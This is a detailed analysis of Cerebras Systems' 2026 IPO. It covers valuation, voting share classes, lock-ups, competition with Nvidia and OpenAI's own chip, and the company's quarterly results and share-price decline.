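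Comparing a valuation based on outstanding shares with a fully diluted one can make the company's value seem to have risen faster than it did. The Next Web wrote that the valuation went from $26.6 billion in April to $56.4 billion at pricing. The April filing contained no price, and $26.6 billion is what the outstanding shares would have been worth at $125, the top of the range announced in May. The $56.4 billion is fully diluted. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) gives a fairer starting point of $35.7 billion, which is also fully diluted and assumes a price of $120. The increase from that figure was 58%.

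Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* compared the $56.4 billion valuation with the $23 billion valuation of three months earlier. That comparison is more reliable because the share price also more than doubled, from $89.02 in the February funding round to $185.

Both counts are valid. The fully diluted value accounts for everyone with a claim on the company, which matters because one customer, OpenAI, can get 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. But it includes shares that OpenAI will earn only if it buys 2 gigawatts of capacity, and in that case Cerebras would also have far more revenue.

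### The largest IPO since when?

The offering was the largest US technology IPO since Uber's in 2019, a claim GamesBeat attributes to CNBC. Uber raised $8.1 billion, more than Cerebras even with the banks' option included. The Next Web called the offering the largest since the 2020 IPO of Snowflake, a data software company, but Snowflake raised $3.8 billion, less than Cerebras, so the comparison has to go further back.

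The claim depends on what counts as a US technology company. Rivian raised about $12 billion in 2021, but it makes electric vehicles and is usually classed as a carmaker. AskFuzz also called the offering the largest semiconductor IPO in US history, ahead of the 2023 listing of the British chip designer Arm. That is correct too, since Arm raised about $4.9 billion.

### Three classes of shares

Cerebras has three classes of shares, which have the same claim on its profits but different voting rights.

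- **Class A** shares, the kind sold in the IPO, have one vote each.
- **Class B** shares have 20 votes each. Nearly all the earlier shareholders, including founders, staff and investment funds, held this class when the offering closed.
- **Class N** shares, the kind that G42 holds and that OpenAI's and Amazon's warrants cover, have no votes.

Cerebras calculated that Class B holders would have 99.2% of the votes after the IPO. That figure leaves out the banks' option and about 10.8 million staff shares that were due to change from Class B to Class A. With both included, the Class B holders have about 98.7% and the IPO buyers about 1%.

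No single shareholder controls the company. Feldman had about 5.4% of the votes after the offering. The largest holder was the fund manager Fidelity, with 10.9%, followed by the venture capital firm Benchmark, with 9.4%. The directors, executives and shareholders with stakes above 5% had 50.8% between them, but they don't have to vote together. An agreement on how some of them would vote for directors ended with the IPO.

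The founders could gain control later, because Class B shares normally turn into Class A when their owner sells them. Venture capital funds usually sell within a few years of an IPO, and each sale would increase the voting power of those who keep their shares. Feldman, his fellow founder Sean Lie and their families held about 12 million shares, not counting options. If they kept all of these and every other Class B share became Class A, they would have about 54% of the votes with 5.5% of the company.

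The Class B shares have no fixed end date. A founder's Class B shares convert to Class A six months after that founder has left both the staff and the board. All remaining Class B shares convert six months after the last of four named founders has left.

These rules make little difference to someone who plans to hold a few shares for a year. They matter more to large funds, which might want to replace the directors or support a takeover. Some stock indexes exclude or limit companies with several share classes, so funds that track them may be unable to buy the shares.

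### What stood behind each $185 share

A company's net tangible book value is the accounting value of its cash, equipment and other physical or financial assets, minus its debts. Cerebras put its net tangible book value at $29.51 a share after the IPO, $155.49 less than buyers paid. The figure had been $5.07 before the sale, so most of the $29.51 was the buyers' money.

The $29.51 figure is probably too low. Cerebras counted the about 11.4 million shares from its February 2026 funding round but not the $1 billion the round raised, because it used a balance sheet from December 2025. Adding that money gives about $34 a share.

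Cerebras also understated what earlier shareholders had paid. It gave an average of $5.07 a share, which repeats the book value per share. The accounts show $1.93 billion of preferred shares at the end of 2025. Including the February round, earlier shareholders paid an average of about $16 a share, and the IPO buyers paid more than 11 times that.

A large gap between price and book value is normal for a fast-growing technology company, whose designs, software and contracts may be worth far more than their value in the accounts. But the gap shows how much buyers could lose if the growth never came, since they couldn't expect to recover anything like $185 a share from the company's assets.

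Buyers also had to expect their share of the company to shrink. Cerebras said it would fall from 13.9% to 9.9% if all the listed warrants, options and stock awards became shares. Both figures exclude the banks' option. Cerebras had set aside another 46.2 million shares for future staff awards and purchases, and that number can increase every year.

### How Cerebras planned to use the money

Cerebras sold only new shares, so the proceeds went to the company rather than to its earlier investors. It received $6.22 billion after the banks' discount and other expenses. The only specific use it gave for the money was paying $416.1 million in tax on employees' share awards. The other $5.8 billion was for "general corporate purposes", including daily operations, equipment and possible acquisitions, though Cerebras had no agreement to buy another company.

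This wording is common, and it lets management spend the money as it chooses. By the end of June, Cerebras had promised to pay roughly $4.4 billion in rent, mostly for data centers that it also had to fill with machines. Those commitments are a better guide to where the money will go. The company had never paid a dividend and had no plans to start.

### When insiders could sell

Investors who bought in the IPO could sell on the first day, but most earlier shareholders had signed lock-ups. Cerebras released the locked-up shares in stages, whereas many companies release them all on one date, often 180 days after the IPO. The table gives the most that holders could sell at each stage, including shares from staff options and stock awards.

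| Date in 2026 | Shares, millions | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | 2.5 | Staff other than senior executives |
| May 15 | 2.5 | The same staff |
| Second trading day after first-quarter results | 27.7 | Directors, senior executives and outside investors |
| Second trading day after second-quarter results | 36.4 | All groups |
| August 19, September 2 and September 16 | 14.6 each time | All groups |
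| September 30, October 14 and October 28 | 19.4 each time | All groups |
| November 9 | All the rest | All groups |

The May 15 release required the shares to close their first day above $246.05, or 133% of the offer price, which they easily did. Otherwise, staff would have had to wait until after the first-quarter results. The last release would have come earlier if Cerebras had published its third-quarter results before the 180 days ran out, but it didn't publish them until November 12.

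The stages before November 9 covered up to 171.1 million shares, about five times as many as Cerebras sold in the IPO. Spreading them out reduced the risk that a huge number would reach the market on one day. It also meant that supply could grow quickly, from about 37 million freely tradable shares on May 14 to a possible 67 million by late June.

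## Can Cerebras hold its ground against Nvidia and other chipmakers?

Cerebras still sells the fastest inference, but its lead on OpenAI's best models is much smaller than its advertising suggests. In August 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines at up to 750 tokens a second. Seven weeks later it offered a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia GPUs at up to 300 tokens a second. OpenAI, Cerebras's most important customer, is also becoming a competitor because it has designed its own inference chip.

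### How much bigger is Nvidia?

Nvidia's data center business had revenue of $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 380 times the $135.7 million Cerebras had in roughly the same quarter. A year later, Cerebras's quarterly revenue had grown to $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St. Nvidia's data center business took in that much every nine hours in the 2025 quarter, and its sales have grown since.

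The difference means that Nvidia can spend far more on research and place far larger orders with suppliers, but also that Cerebras can grow a great deal without taking much business from Nvidia. At full size, the OpenAI contract would bring Cerebras $5.0 to $6.7 billion a year, about 3% of what Nvidia's data center business would earn in a year at that 2025 pace.

### The rivals in fast inference

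Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, is the successor to Blackwell. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras markets its latest machine, the CS-4, as having roughly 2,000 times Rubin's memory bandwidth. That implies about 21.5 terabytes a second for Rubin, 2.7 times as much as the B200. The CS-4 has only twice the bandwidth of the CS-3, so by this measure Nvidia has gained slightly on Cerebras in the latest generation.

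Nvidia also has a chip that works more like Cerebras's wafer. In December 2025, it licensed technology from Groq, a startup whose inference chips keep the model in SRAM, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. The license was non-exclusive, and Groq remained a separate company. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, more than twice Cerebras's valuation three months earlier. In March 2026, Nvidia presented the first product from the deal, a rack of 256 Groq chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM. A Cerebras CS-4 rack, which holds three wafers, has 132 gigabytes.

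Nvidia sells the Groq chips to work beside its GPUs, which have the memory capacity that SRAM chips lack. The December 2026 collaboration gives Cerebras's machines much the same job. That Nvidia chose to work with Cerebras despite owning a similar product is a good sign for the wafer, and may mean that the Groq chips are slower or in short supply. But Nvidia also has the Groq chips as a replacement if the collaboration goes badly.

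Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers and rent the chips to customers. Google's are called TPUs, and in October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Cerebras may be unable to compete for some orders like this because its contract with OpenAI bars it from serving certain named OpenAI competitors. Amazon's Trainium chips compete with Cerebras's, but Amazon also plans to use them to process prompts for Cerebras's machines.

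AMD, which makes GPUs and owns a stake in Cerebras, is in a similar position. At the CS-4 launch, Cerebras (2026) named AMD's Helios racks and Amazon's Trainium as systems that could process the prompts. In these pairings, the partner sells chips whenever Cerebras does. But AMD and Amazon can also sell their chips to do the whole job, while Cerebras would find it harder to do without a partner because its wafer is comparatively weak at processing prompts.

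OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, may be the most serious threat. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom solely to run language models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that on several leading open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. OpenAI invited them to its labs, so it chose when and where outsiders saw the chip, but they used their own tests. They add that first-generation chips are usually uncompetitive, and that this one took about 16 months from hiring the first team to sending the design for manufacture.

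The chips that Jalapeño beat did not include Cerebras's, and a chip can produce more tokens in total than a wafer while being slower for each user. OpenAI could therefore use Jalapeño for most of its work and keep Cerebras for customers who need fast responses. Even so, OpenAI now has an alternative when it decides whether to buy the optional 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras.

### OpenAI's fastest mode moves to Nvidia

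Ultrafast is OpenAI's fastest and most expensive way of running a model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published on August 13, introduced it as a service "powered by Cerebras". It ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, up to 14 times faster than Standard mode. Only select business customers could use it, and OpenAI planned to admit more as capacity grew.

At its developer conference on September 29, OpenAI extended the name to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI光速上新GPT-6.1 Sol！一晚上25项更新，都在这里了* (衡宇, 2026) reports that the mode reached up to 300 tokens a second in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, about eight times the normal speed. For developers who connected their own software, the gain was at most about six times. A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was to get the mode later.

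Nvidia announced on October 1 that the new Ultrafast mode of GPT-6 Astra runs on its Blackwell GPUs (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). The post mentions only Astra, so it doesn't show which chips would serve GPT-6.1 Sol. It appeared on Nvidia's own blog, but two OpenAI executives confirmed its main point. Uday Ruddarraju, who leads computing technology at OpenAI, said the company had used its internal models to speed up inference on the GPUs.

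Anthropic also sells a fast mode. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras blog post, compares it with the August service, and the speed in the last row below is calculated from that comparison.

| Service | Chips | Top speed, tokens/s | Speed compared with the same model's Standard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, August 2026 | Cerebras | 750 | 14 times |
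| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, October 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | 300 | 8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | not stated | about 150 | not stated |

Cerebras was 2.5 times as fast as the GPUs in OpenAI's two services, but they ran different models. Astra is probably the larger one, because it costs five times as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, and the figures imply that it writes about 38 tokens a second in Standard mode, compared with 54 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing each model with its own Standard mode partly corrects for this and reduces Cerebras's advantage to 1.75 times. This comparison is also imperfect, because Standard speed depends partly on how many customers share each machine.

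### Can GPUs match the wafer?

GPUs had not matched the speed of Cerebras's wafer by October, but they had come much closer than Cerebras and some independent analysts expected. In its CS-4 announcement, Cerebras claimed speeds "that GPU systems can’t come near". The next day, Xie and colleagues predicted that Blackwell GPUs would still reach at most 200 tokens a second per user in theory and about 100 in practice, but six weeks later OpenAI was selling 300. Xie and colleagues also expected about 2,000 tokens a second from the CS-3 on leading models, far more than the 750 that OpenAI advertised.

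The physical argument for the wafer still holds, because better software can't raise the speed limit that a GPU's memory sets. But GPUs had evidently been running further below that limit than it seemed, and OpenAI's engineers found a lot of room to speed them up. Er argues that Cerebras's approach scales smoothly with the size of the model, "paving the way for a continued speed advantage on future frontier models". Astra was the next such model, but OpenAI launched its fastest mode on GPUs.

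One possible reason for that choice is that Cerebras did not have enough machines running, since OpenAI was still rationing access to the first Ultrafast service for lack of capacity. This explanation would be the least worrying for the technology, but Cerebras could lose the contract if it delivers capacity late. Astra may instead need too many wafers to be worth running on them. Memory was already tight with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Xie and colleagues expected OpenAI to limit to 256,000 tokens of text on Cerebras, about a quarter of what the model can handle elsewhere. Or OpenAI may have decided that 300 tokens a second was fast enough.

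Cerebras's own tests show why that last explanation is plausible. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, Er reports that Ultrafast finished the work 5.6 times faster than Standard, although it generated tokens up to 14 times faster. Part of each task, such as running a program and waiting for the result, takes the same time on any chip. If token generation was 14 times faster throughout, that fixed part took up about 12% of Standard's time.

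A job that took 100 minutes in Standard mode would then take 18 minutes on Cerebras and 23 minutes on a service that wrote tokens eight times faster than Standard. Someone in a live conversation might well notice the difference in token speed, but a programmer who has handed over a long job would save only five minutes by paying for the faster chip.

Nvidia's Rubin should narrow the lead of Cerebras's current machines. If Ultrafast's speed on Rubin rose in line with memory bandwidth, it would go from 300 tokens a second to about 800. The real gain would probably be smaller, because other delays matter more as memory gets faster. The CS-4 would also raise Cerebras's speed, perhaps to 1,500 tokens a second for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, so Cerebras would most likely remain a few times faster.

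OpenAI's use of GPUs doesn't change its take-or-pay commitment, but it matters for the sales that Cerebras has not yet made.

### Software habits and the premium price

Most AI engineers learned on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Years of tools, libraries and expertise depend on it. In a 24/7 Wall St. article comparing Nvidia and Cerebras, Sirois (2026) argues that this "developer gravity" protects Nvidia more than the speed of its chips does.

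CUDA hardly matters to many of Cerebras's customers. They rent a model over the internet, sending it text and getting text back, and Cerebras's engineers adapt the model to the wafer. By running its own cloud, Cerebras removed much of the software obstacle, but it also made leaving easy, because customers can usually switch to another provider with a small change to their own software.

CUDA matters more to companies that buy machines or develop models. They want to use the same chips for training one month and inference the next, and GPUs allow that. Xie and colleagues warn that a buyer who pairs Cerebras's machines with other chips has to fix the ratio between them when ordering. The right ratio can change during the five or more years the equipment lasts. For example, models that reason at length increased the work of writing answers, and then coding agents that reuse earlier text reduced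 the work of processing prompts.

AI may make CUDA more or less valuable. If models can write fast low-level code for any chip, engineers' habit of using CUDA should matter less, which would help Cerebras. So far, the benefit has gone at least partly to Nvidia. Harris reports that Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, credited Nvidia's "deep investment in tooling and documentation" with making OpenAI's models exceptionally good at programming Nvidia's GPUs. Cerebras has far fewer outside programmers, so there is presumably much less public code from which models can learn to program its chips.

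A premium price is reasonable as long as nobody else sells anything similar. In autumn 2026, Cerebras charged about twice as much as Azure for the same test task and finished it in about a quarter of the time. Shan and colleagues, writing about fast GPU software in August, took the success of premium fast modes as proof that users will pay for speed. This demand helps Cerebras, but it has also given Nvidia and OpenAI a reason to build fast modes of their own. Customers who once had to choose between 50 and 750 tokens a second may now be able to get 300 at a lower price.

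### One factory for every wafer

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactures all of Cerebras's wafers on its 5-nanometer process. Cerebras buys them through individual orders, and TSMC has made no long-term commitment to reserve capacity. Moving to another manufacturer would be unusually difficult because Cerebras and TSMC jointly developed the way to run wires between the dies. Another foundry would have to learn the technique and then produce wafers with as few serious faults.

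Cerebras needs few wafers by TSMC's standards. A CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, according to Xie and colleagues, or about 43 kilowatts per wafer. At that rate, OpenAI's 750 megawatts would require at most about 17,000 wafers over three years, or 480 a month. Using the CS-3, which draws about 23 kilowatts, would require about 900 a month. TSMC processes well over a million wafers a month.

TSMC could therefore easily find room for Cerebras, but it would also lose little by serving Cerebras last. Nvidia also depends on TSMC, and if capacity ran short, TSMC would have good reason to supply its largest customers first. An earthquake or a conflict over Taiwan would hurt both Cerebras and Nvidia, but Nvidia could more easily survive a long interruption. Even a moderate delay could cause Cerebras to miss the delivery dates in its OpenAI contract.

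### What Cerebras says in reply

One of Cerebras's better arguments is that its wafer-sized chip doesn't need HBM, the separate memory that GPUs use, which is in short supply. Only a few companies make HBM, and AI chipmakers compete for it, but a shortage can't hold up Cerebras's production. The advantage is weaker when Cerebras works with a partner, because the Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips that process the prompts all use HBM, and a customer who can't get those chips can't build the combined system.

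Feldman also argues that long waits and high prices for GPUs help Cerebras sell hardware. Wheatley notes that much of Cerebras's own backlog belongs to OpenAI, which implies that other buyers can get their orders sooner. But the effect did not yet show in hardware revenue, which fell to $68.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 from $96.8 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St. One weak quarter doesn't refute Feldman, because hardware sales are irregular and Cerebras also needs machines for its own cloud. Still, if customers were turning to Cerebras because they couldn't get GPUs, their orders should appear in hardware sales.

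The third reply is that the technology will keep improving. The CS-4 still uses the third-generation wafer, now called the WSE-3 Turbo, with about twice the power. Xie and colleagues think it will cost about as much per wafer as the CS-3, so a customer could get nearly twice the speed for the same money. The CS-4 also has half as many components, and Cerebras expects installation to take hours instead of days, which would help it meet the OpenAI deadlines.

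The claim that the CS-4 is up to 30 times faster than GPUs needs some care. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* traces that figure to a comparison with unnamed GPU systems on one model, gpt-oss-120b. That model is much smaller than the ones OpenAI sells at premium prices.

Cerebras also claims, based partly on projections, that the "CS-4 solution" produces up to ten times as many tokens per watt as the CS-3. Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best from the machine itself, since it does twice the work with nearly twice the power. Most of the tenfold gain would therefore have to come from outside the machine, probably from letting other companies' chips process the prompts.

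Cerebras should follow with a new wafer in 2027. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* cites Reuters for the date and reports that Feldman expects its systems to be four times as fast by the end of that year. Xie and colleagues describe a promise to double speed roughly every year and a target of 20 times the throughput by 2027. Throughput is the total output for all users, so Cerebras could reach that target without making each answer 20 times faster.

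Cerebras first said that CS-4 shipments would begin in the third quarter of 2026. In mid-November the machine was about to enter volume production and a later system was in testing, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), so any early shipments were probably small. Techzine reports that Cerebras expects to deliver 600 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027. If the reported schedule of 250 megawatts a year is right, OpenAI is due 500 by then, which may leave only about 100 for all other customers.

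### Would the lead last?

A more useful comparison than any so far would run the same large model on the CS-4 and on Rubin and Nvidia's Groq racks, with long prompts, many users and published prices. If Cerebras were still several times faster at a price customers accept, its lead would have survived both better GPU software and a new generation of Nvidia chips. A large lead on gpt-oss-120b alone would be weak evidence of a similar lead on the models that bring in the most money.

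OpenAI's purchases will be stronger evidence of whether Cerebras can compete than any benchmark, because OpenAI knows what its models cost to run on wafers, GPUs and Jalapeño, and it has customers who pay extra for speed. If it buys the optional 1.25 gigawatts after Jalapeño is in wide use, it must think the wafer does something its other chips can't. The warrant weakens this evidence a little, because OpenAI also earns nearly free shares as it takes more capacity. A similar-sized order from a company without such a warrant would be more convincing.

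If the 2027 wafer has much more memory than the current 44 gigabytes, large models will be cheaper to serve. If Cerebras again adds speed but little memory, it will have to rely more on chips from partners, which can also sell directly to its customers.

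## Has the business done what the prospectus led investors to expect?

So far, Cerebras has mostly done what the prospectus led investors to expect. It has published three sets of quarterly results since it listed, and its revenue, by its own core measure, beat its forecast both times it had given one. As the prospectus had warned, margins fell and the company took a large charge for staff shares. But Cerebras is late in delivering the first computing capacity for OpenAI, and most of its expected revenue depends on that capacity. On December 4, 2026, the shares closed at $105.36, 43% below the offer price.

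### The warnings and the results

Cerebras told investors in the prospectus to expect start-up costs at new data centers, lower margins in the near term and slower growth in reported revenue. It also expected a $370.9 million charge in the second quarter for restricted stock units, shares that staff could collect only after an IPO.

The figures below are in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise. The first- and second-quarter figures come from Cerebras's releases of June 23 (Cerebras, 2026) and August 12 (Cerebras, 2026). Most third-quarter figures come from 24/7 Wall St., which drew on the SEC filing of November 12. The third-quarter gross margin comes from *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a Chinese news brief by 第一财经.

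| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 92% | 103% | 70% |
| Cloud and other services (GAAP) | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Hardware (GAAP) | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |
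| GAAP net loss | 14.0 | 450.5 | about 160 |
| GAAP net loss per share | $0.22 | $2.98 | $0.67 |
| Backlog | $25.0 billion | $25.4 billion | $26.1 billion |
| Core revenue forecast, next quarter | about 194 | 214 to 216 | 310 to 330 |
| Core revenue forecast, all of 2026 | 855 to 865 | 880 to 890 | 940 to 960 |

The stock charge was almost exactly as large as Cerebras had said it would be. Stock-based compensation rose from $9.6 million in the first quarter to $377.0 million in the second, and accounted for most of that quarter's net loss. It was still $155.1 million in the third quarter, so paying staff in shares is now a large regular cost, not only a one-time charge at the IPO for earlier awards.

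Reported growth slowed in each quarter, and GAAP revenue fell from the first quarter to the second, mostly because of the warrants that Cerebras had given its customers. The deduction for these warrants rose from $2.1 million to $44.3 million, and without it revenue would have risen.

The warrants also account for much of the fall in gross margin. Adding back the second-quarter deduction alone would raise the margin from 14% to 31%. In hardware, the deduction equalled about a third of core revenue and left a GAAP gross margin of 1.8%. At the end of June, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet to deduct from future revenue, up from $152 million six months earlier.

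Core gross margin, which leaves out the warrants and staff shares, fell from about 47% to 41% in the second quarter as the company paid for data centers. In June, Cerebras had forecast 36% to 38%.

Cerebras's operating losses were also smaller than it had forecast. It expected a core operating margin of about −31% in the second quarter and reported −16%. For the third quarter it expected about −24% and reported −14%, as Wheatley noted. The simplest explanation is that Cerebras forecast cautiously. Some data centers may also have opened later than planned, which would have postponed costs as well as revenue.

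### From $210.8 million to $230.9 million

To get from GAAP revenue to core revenue in the third quarter, Cerebras added back the warrant deductions and removed the data center costs it passes on:

$210.8 million + $36.4 million − $16.3 million = $230.9 million

The $16.3 million is the remainder implied by the other three figures. Cerebras treats these costs as separate from its main business because it pays them on behalf of particular customers and earns little on them.

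The adjustment makes a large difference to hardware revenue. GAAP hardware revenue fell 29% from a year earlier, from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Core hardware revenue was $86 million, according to 第一财经, so the fall before warrants was 11%. In the second quarter, GAAP hardware revenue fell 23% while core hardware revenue rose 17%. Customers bought more machines that quarter than a year earlier, but they received shares as part of the deal.

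The breakdown is less favorable for the cloud. Analysts had expected core revenue of $214.7 million, including $64.6 million from hardware, which leaves about $150 million for cloud and other services. Hardware revenue beat its estimate by $21 million, and cloud revenue was about $145 million. If the same analysts made both estimates, hardware accounted for all of the third-quarter beat, and the cloud fell slightly short. Core cloud revenue grew 13% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 60% the quarter before.

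### Did it lose 67 cents a share or earn 12?

Press reports gave two very different results for the third quarter, for which analysts had expected a loss of $0.14 a share. 24/7 Wall St. reported a GAAP loss of $0.67 a share, while EconoTimes reported adjusted earnings of $0.12. Wheatley also gave the $0.67 loss but described it as excluding stock compensation and similar costs.

The $0.67 is the loss per share after those costs, as 24/7 Wall St. wrote. 证券时报 put core net income at $29.8 million. Subtracting $155.1 million of stock compensation and $36.4 million of warrant deductions gives a loss of about $162 million, or $0.67 per share on roughly 240 million shares. That share count is about right, because Cerebras had 226.5 million shares in June and accounting rules also count vested shares that a holder can collect for almost nothing, such as OpenAI's.

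Wheatley had made the same mistake in June. *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (Wheatley, 2026) said the first-quarter loss of $0.22 a share excluded stock compensation, but the Cerebras quarterly report gives $0.22 as the GAAP loss ($14.0 million divided by 62.8 million shares).

The analysts' estimates were evidently for the adjusted figures, because their third-quarter revenue estimate of $214.7 million falls within Cerebras's forecast range for core revenue. The fair comparison is therefore a profit of $0.12 against an expected loss of $0.14.

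That profit came from outside the business of selling chips and computing time. A core operating margin of −14% means that operations lost about $32 million, even excluding the cost of staff shares and warrants, so Cerebras needed about $62 million from other sources to reach its core net income of $29.8 million. Most of the $62 million was probably interest on its cash and investments, which stood at $8.6 billion in June, largely because of the IPO. 证券时报 correctly reported that the company had moved into profit on this measure, but the interest income should shrink as Cerebras spends the money on data centers.

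### How much capacity does OpenAI have?

Feldman disclosed on the day of the third-quarter results that delivery of OpenAI's first block of capacity was behind schedule. A news flash from Sina Finance (2026) attributes this to delays in contracts for data center space. It doesn't give the length of the delay or the amount of capacity OpenAI has received.

At full size, the OpenAI contract should bring in $5.0 to $6.7 billion a year for 750 megawatts, or about $1.7 to $2.2 million per megawatt each quarter. OpenAI accounted for about $72 million of third-quarter revenue, which at that rate would pay for roughly 32 to 43 megawatts. If all of the quarter's warrant deductions were related to OpenAI, adding them back would raise the estimate to at most 65 megawatts.

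OpenAI was reportedly due 250 megawatts in 2026. By this estimate, it had an average of an eighth to a quarter of that in the third quarter. It could have had more by the end of the quarter, because capacity that Cerebras switched on in late September would hardly show up in third-quarter revenue.

The fourth-quarter forecast suggests a big increase in capacity, but not to 250 megawatts. Cerebras expects core revenue to rise by $79 to $99 million. If all of that came from OpenAI, it would pay for another 36 to 59 megawatts, bringing the quarter's average to about 125 megawatts at most. Cerebras could still meet the reported schedule by opening a lot of capacity in the last days of December, but that seems unlikely after a delay it has already admitted.

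Deliveries have at least been growing. Cerebras is repaying OpenAI's $1 billion loan by supplying services, and the balance fell by $64.7 million in the second quarter, three times as much as in the first. At the end of June, Cerebras classed $736.0 million of the remaining $918.2 million as due within a year, so it must have expected to supply OpenAI with far more by mid-2027.

OpenAI can end part or all of the contract over late delivery, but there was no sign by the end of September that it had. The backlog rose to $26.1 billion in the third quarter, and canceling a large part of a $20 billion contract would have cut it sharply. The backlog figure is older than Feldman's disclosure, though, so the terms could have changed later. The June and August releases don't mention service credits, the discounts a provider owes a customer for poor service.

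### Why space is the bottleneck

Management has presented data center space as the main limit on growth since the company's first results. Dina reported in June that the shortage was squeezing margins. Chips, manufacturing capacity and money were less scarce. By August, Cerebras said it had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC, and that new factory lines at three contract manufacturers would increase production capacity more than tenfold during 2026. It also had $8.6 billion in cash and investments.

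The shortage led Cerebras to lease back machines it had sold to customers. These leases reduced gross margin by about five percentage points, according to Zhitong Finance's account of the August call with analysts. Leasing capacity this way is expensive because the customers who own the machines presumably want a return on them.

The company's published totals make its supply of data center space look better than it is. The 600 megawatts it announced in August and the 700 it had secured by November include both space already running and space due by the end of 2027. Cerebras hasn't said how much was running. A data center that opens in December 2027 counts in full toward the 700 megawatts but will bring in almost no revenue that year.

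Cerebras's most ambitious forecast is that its revenue will triple in 2027, to roughly $2.85 billion by EconoTimes' calculation. At the prices implied by OpenAI's contract, earning that extra $1.9 billion or so over 2026 would take about 215 to 285 more megawatts running for the whole year, or more if they open partway through.

Investors who read the April filing closely could already have expected growth on the scale Cerebras now forecasts. When it filed, the company reportedly expected to turn about $3.7 billion of its backlog into revenue in 2026 and 2027 combined, and its current forecasts for the two years total $3.8 billion. For 2027 alone, analysts expected slightly more than the company forecasts, at $2.92 billion. The forecast shows that management still thinks it can catch up after the delay.

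Feldman has also blamed public opinion for the shortage. *'Shouldn't be allowed to talk in public'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that he said talk of AI doom had turned small towns against data centers. Local opposition can slow construction, but late contracts held up OpenAI's capacity, and those may have other causes, such as power supplies, prices or the large chillers that Cerebras's machines need.

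Opening data centers is also using up cash quickly. Cerebras spent $416.9 million on property and equipment in the second quarter, more than in all of 2025, and its operations used another $59.8 million. At that rate its cash would last more than four years, but tripling revenue will require much higher spending. By November, six months after an IPO that raised $6.4 billion, Feldman was considering ways to finance growing demand.

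Customers' advance deposits fell from $368.4 million to $242.7 million during the second quarter, leaving Cerebras with less customer money to work with. The deposits come mostly from hardware buyers, so the fall may also be an early sign of weaker hardware orders from Abu Dhabi.

### The share price after the first day

The shares reached $386.34 on May 14 and have not been close to that since. The table lists the available prices. The November 11 and 30 prices are calculated from reports of how far the shares were below the $185 offer price.

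| Date in 2026 | Price | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | $386.34 high, $311.07 close | First day of trading |
| June 5 | $201.01 | No results yet |
| June 22 | $224.43 | Day before the first results |
| June 23, after hours | about $202 | Forecast of lower margins |
| November 11 | about $102 | Last lock-up release two days earlier |
| November 20 | about $83 | Eight days after third-quarter results |
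| November 30 | just under $100 | Day before the Nvidia announcement |
| December 1 | $126.11 | Nvidia collaboration |
| December 4 | $105.36 | Report that OpenAI's revenue was below target |

More than half of the fall from the first day's close had happened by June 5, when the shares lost 6.7% to close at $201.01 (MarketBeat (2026)). Cerebras had not yet published any results, so they can't have caused this part of the fall. Insider selling can't have caused much of it either, since the lock-ups had released at most 5 million shares. Most likely, a shortage of shares had pushed the first-day price too high.

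The shares then fell about 10% in after-hours trading in response to the June results. Revenue had beaten estimates, and Wheatley attributed the drop to the forecast that core gross margin would fall to between 36% and 38%. Cerebras had warned of lower margins in the prospectus six weeks earlier but had not given a figure.

The shares fell again in August, although SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) described the results as good. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* and Barchart's *Cerebras Stock Sinks 12% on Q2 Revenue Miss* give different figures for the fall, which may cover different periods. Barchart's is for the Thursday after the results, and Tom's Hardware's could be for the hours just after their release.

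The "revenue miss" in Barchart's headline was probably the same kind of mistake as the one over earnings per share. Barchart compared GAAP revenue of $180 million with an estimate of $194 million, but $194 million was Cerebras's forecast for core revenue. Core revenue was $209.9 million, which beat the estimate by 8%. Some investors may have sold because of the wrong comparison, but professional fund managers are unlikely to have still believed it a day later.

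The shares fell further in October. Early that month, Nvidia announced that OpenAI's newest Ultrafast mode ran on Nvidia's GPUs, which raised doubts about how much OpenAI would need Cerebras. The shares reached a record low in November, recovered a little, and then rose about another 17% in late trading on November 12, when Cerebras raised its forecasts and announced its deal with Microsoft. By November 20 they had fallen to about $83, less than the $89.02 that private investors had paid in February.

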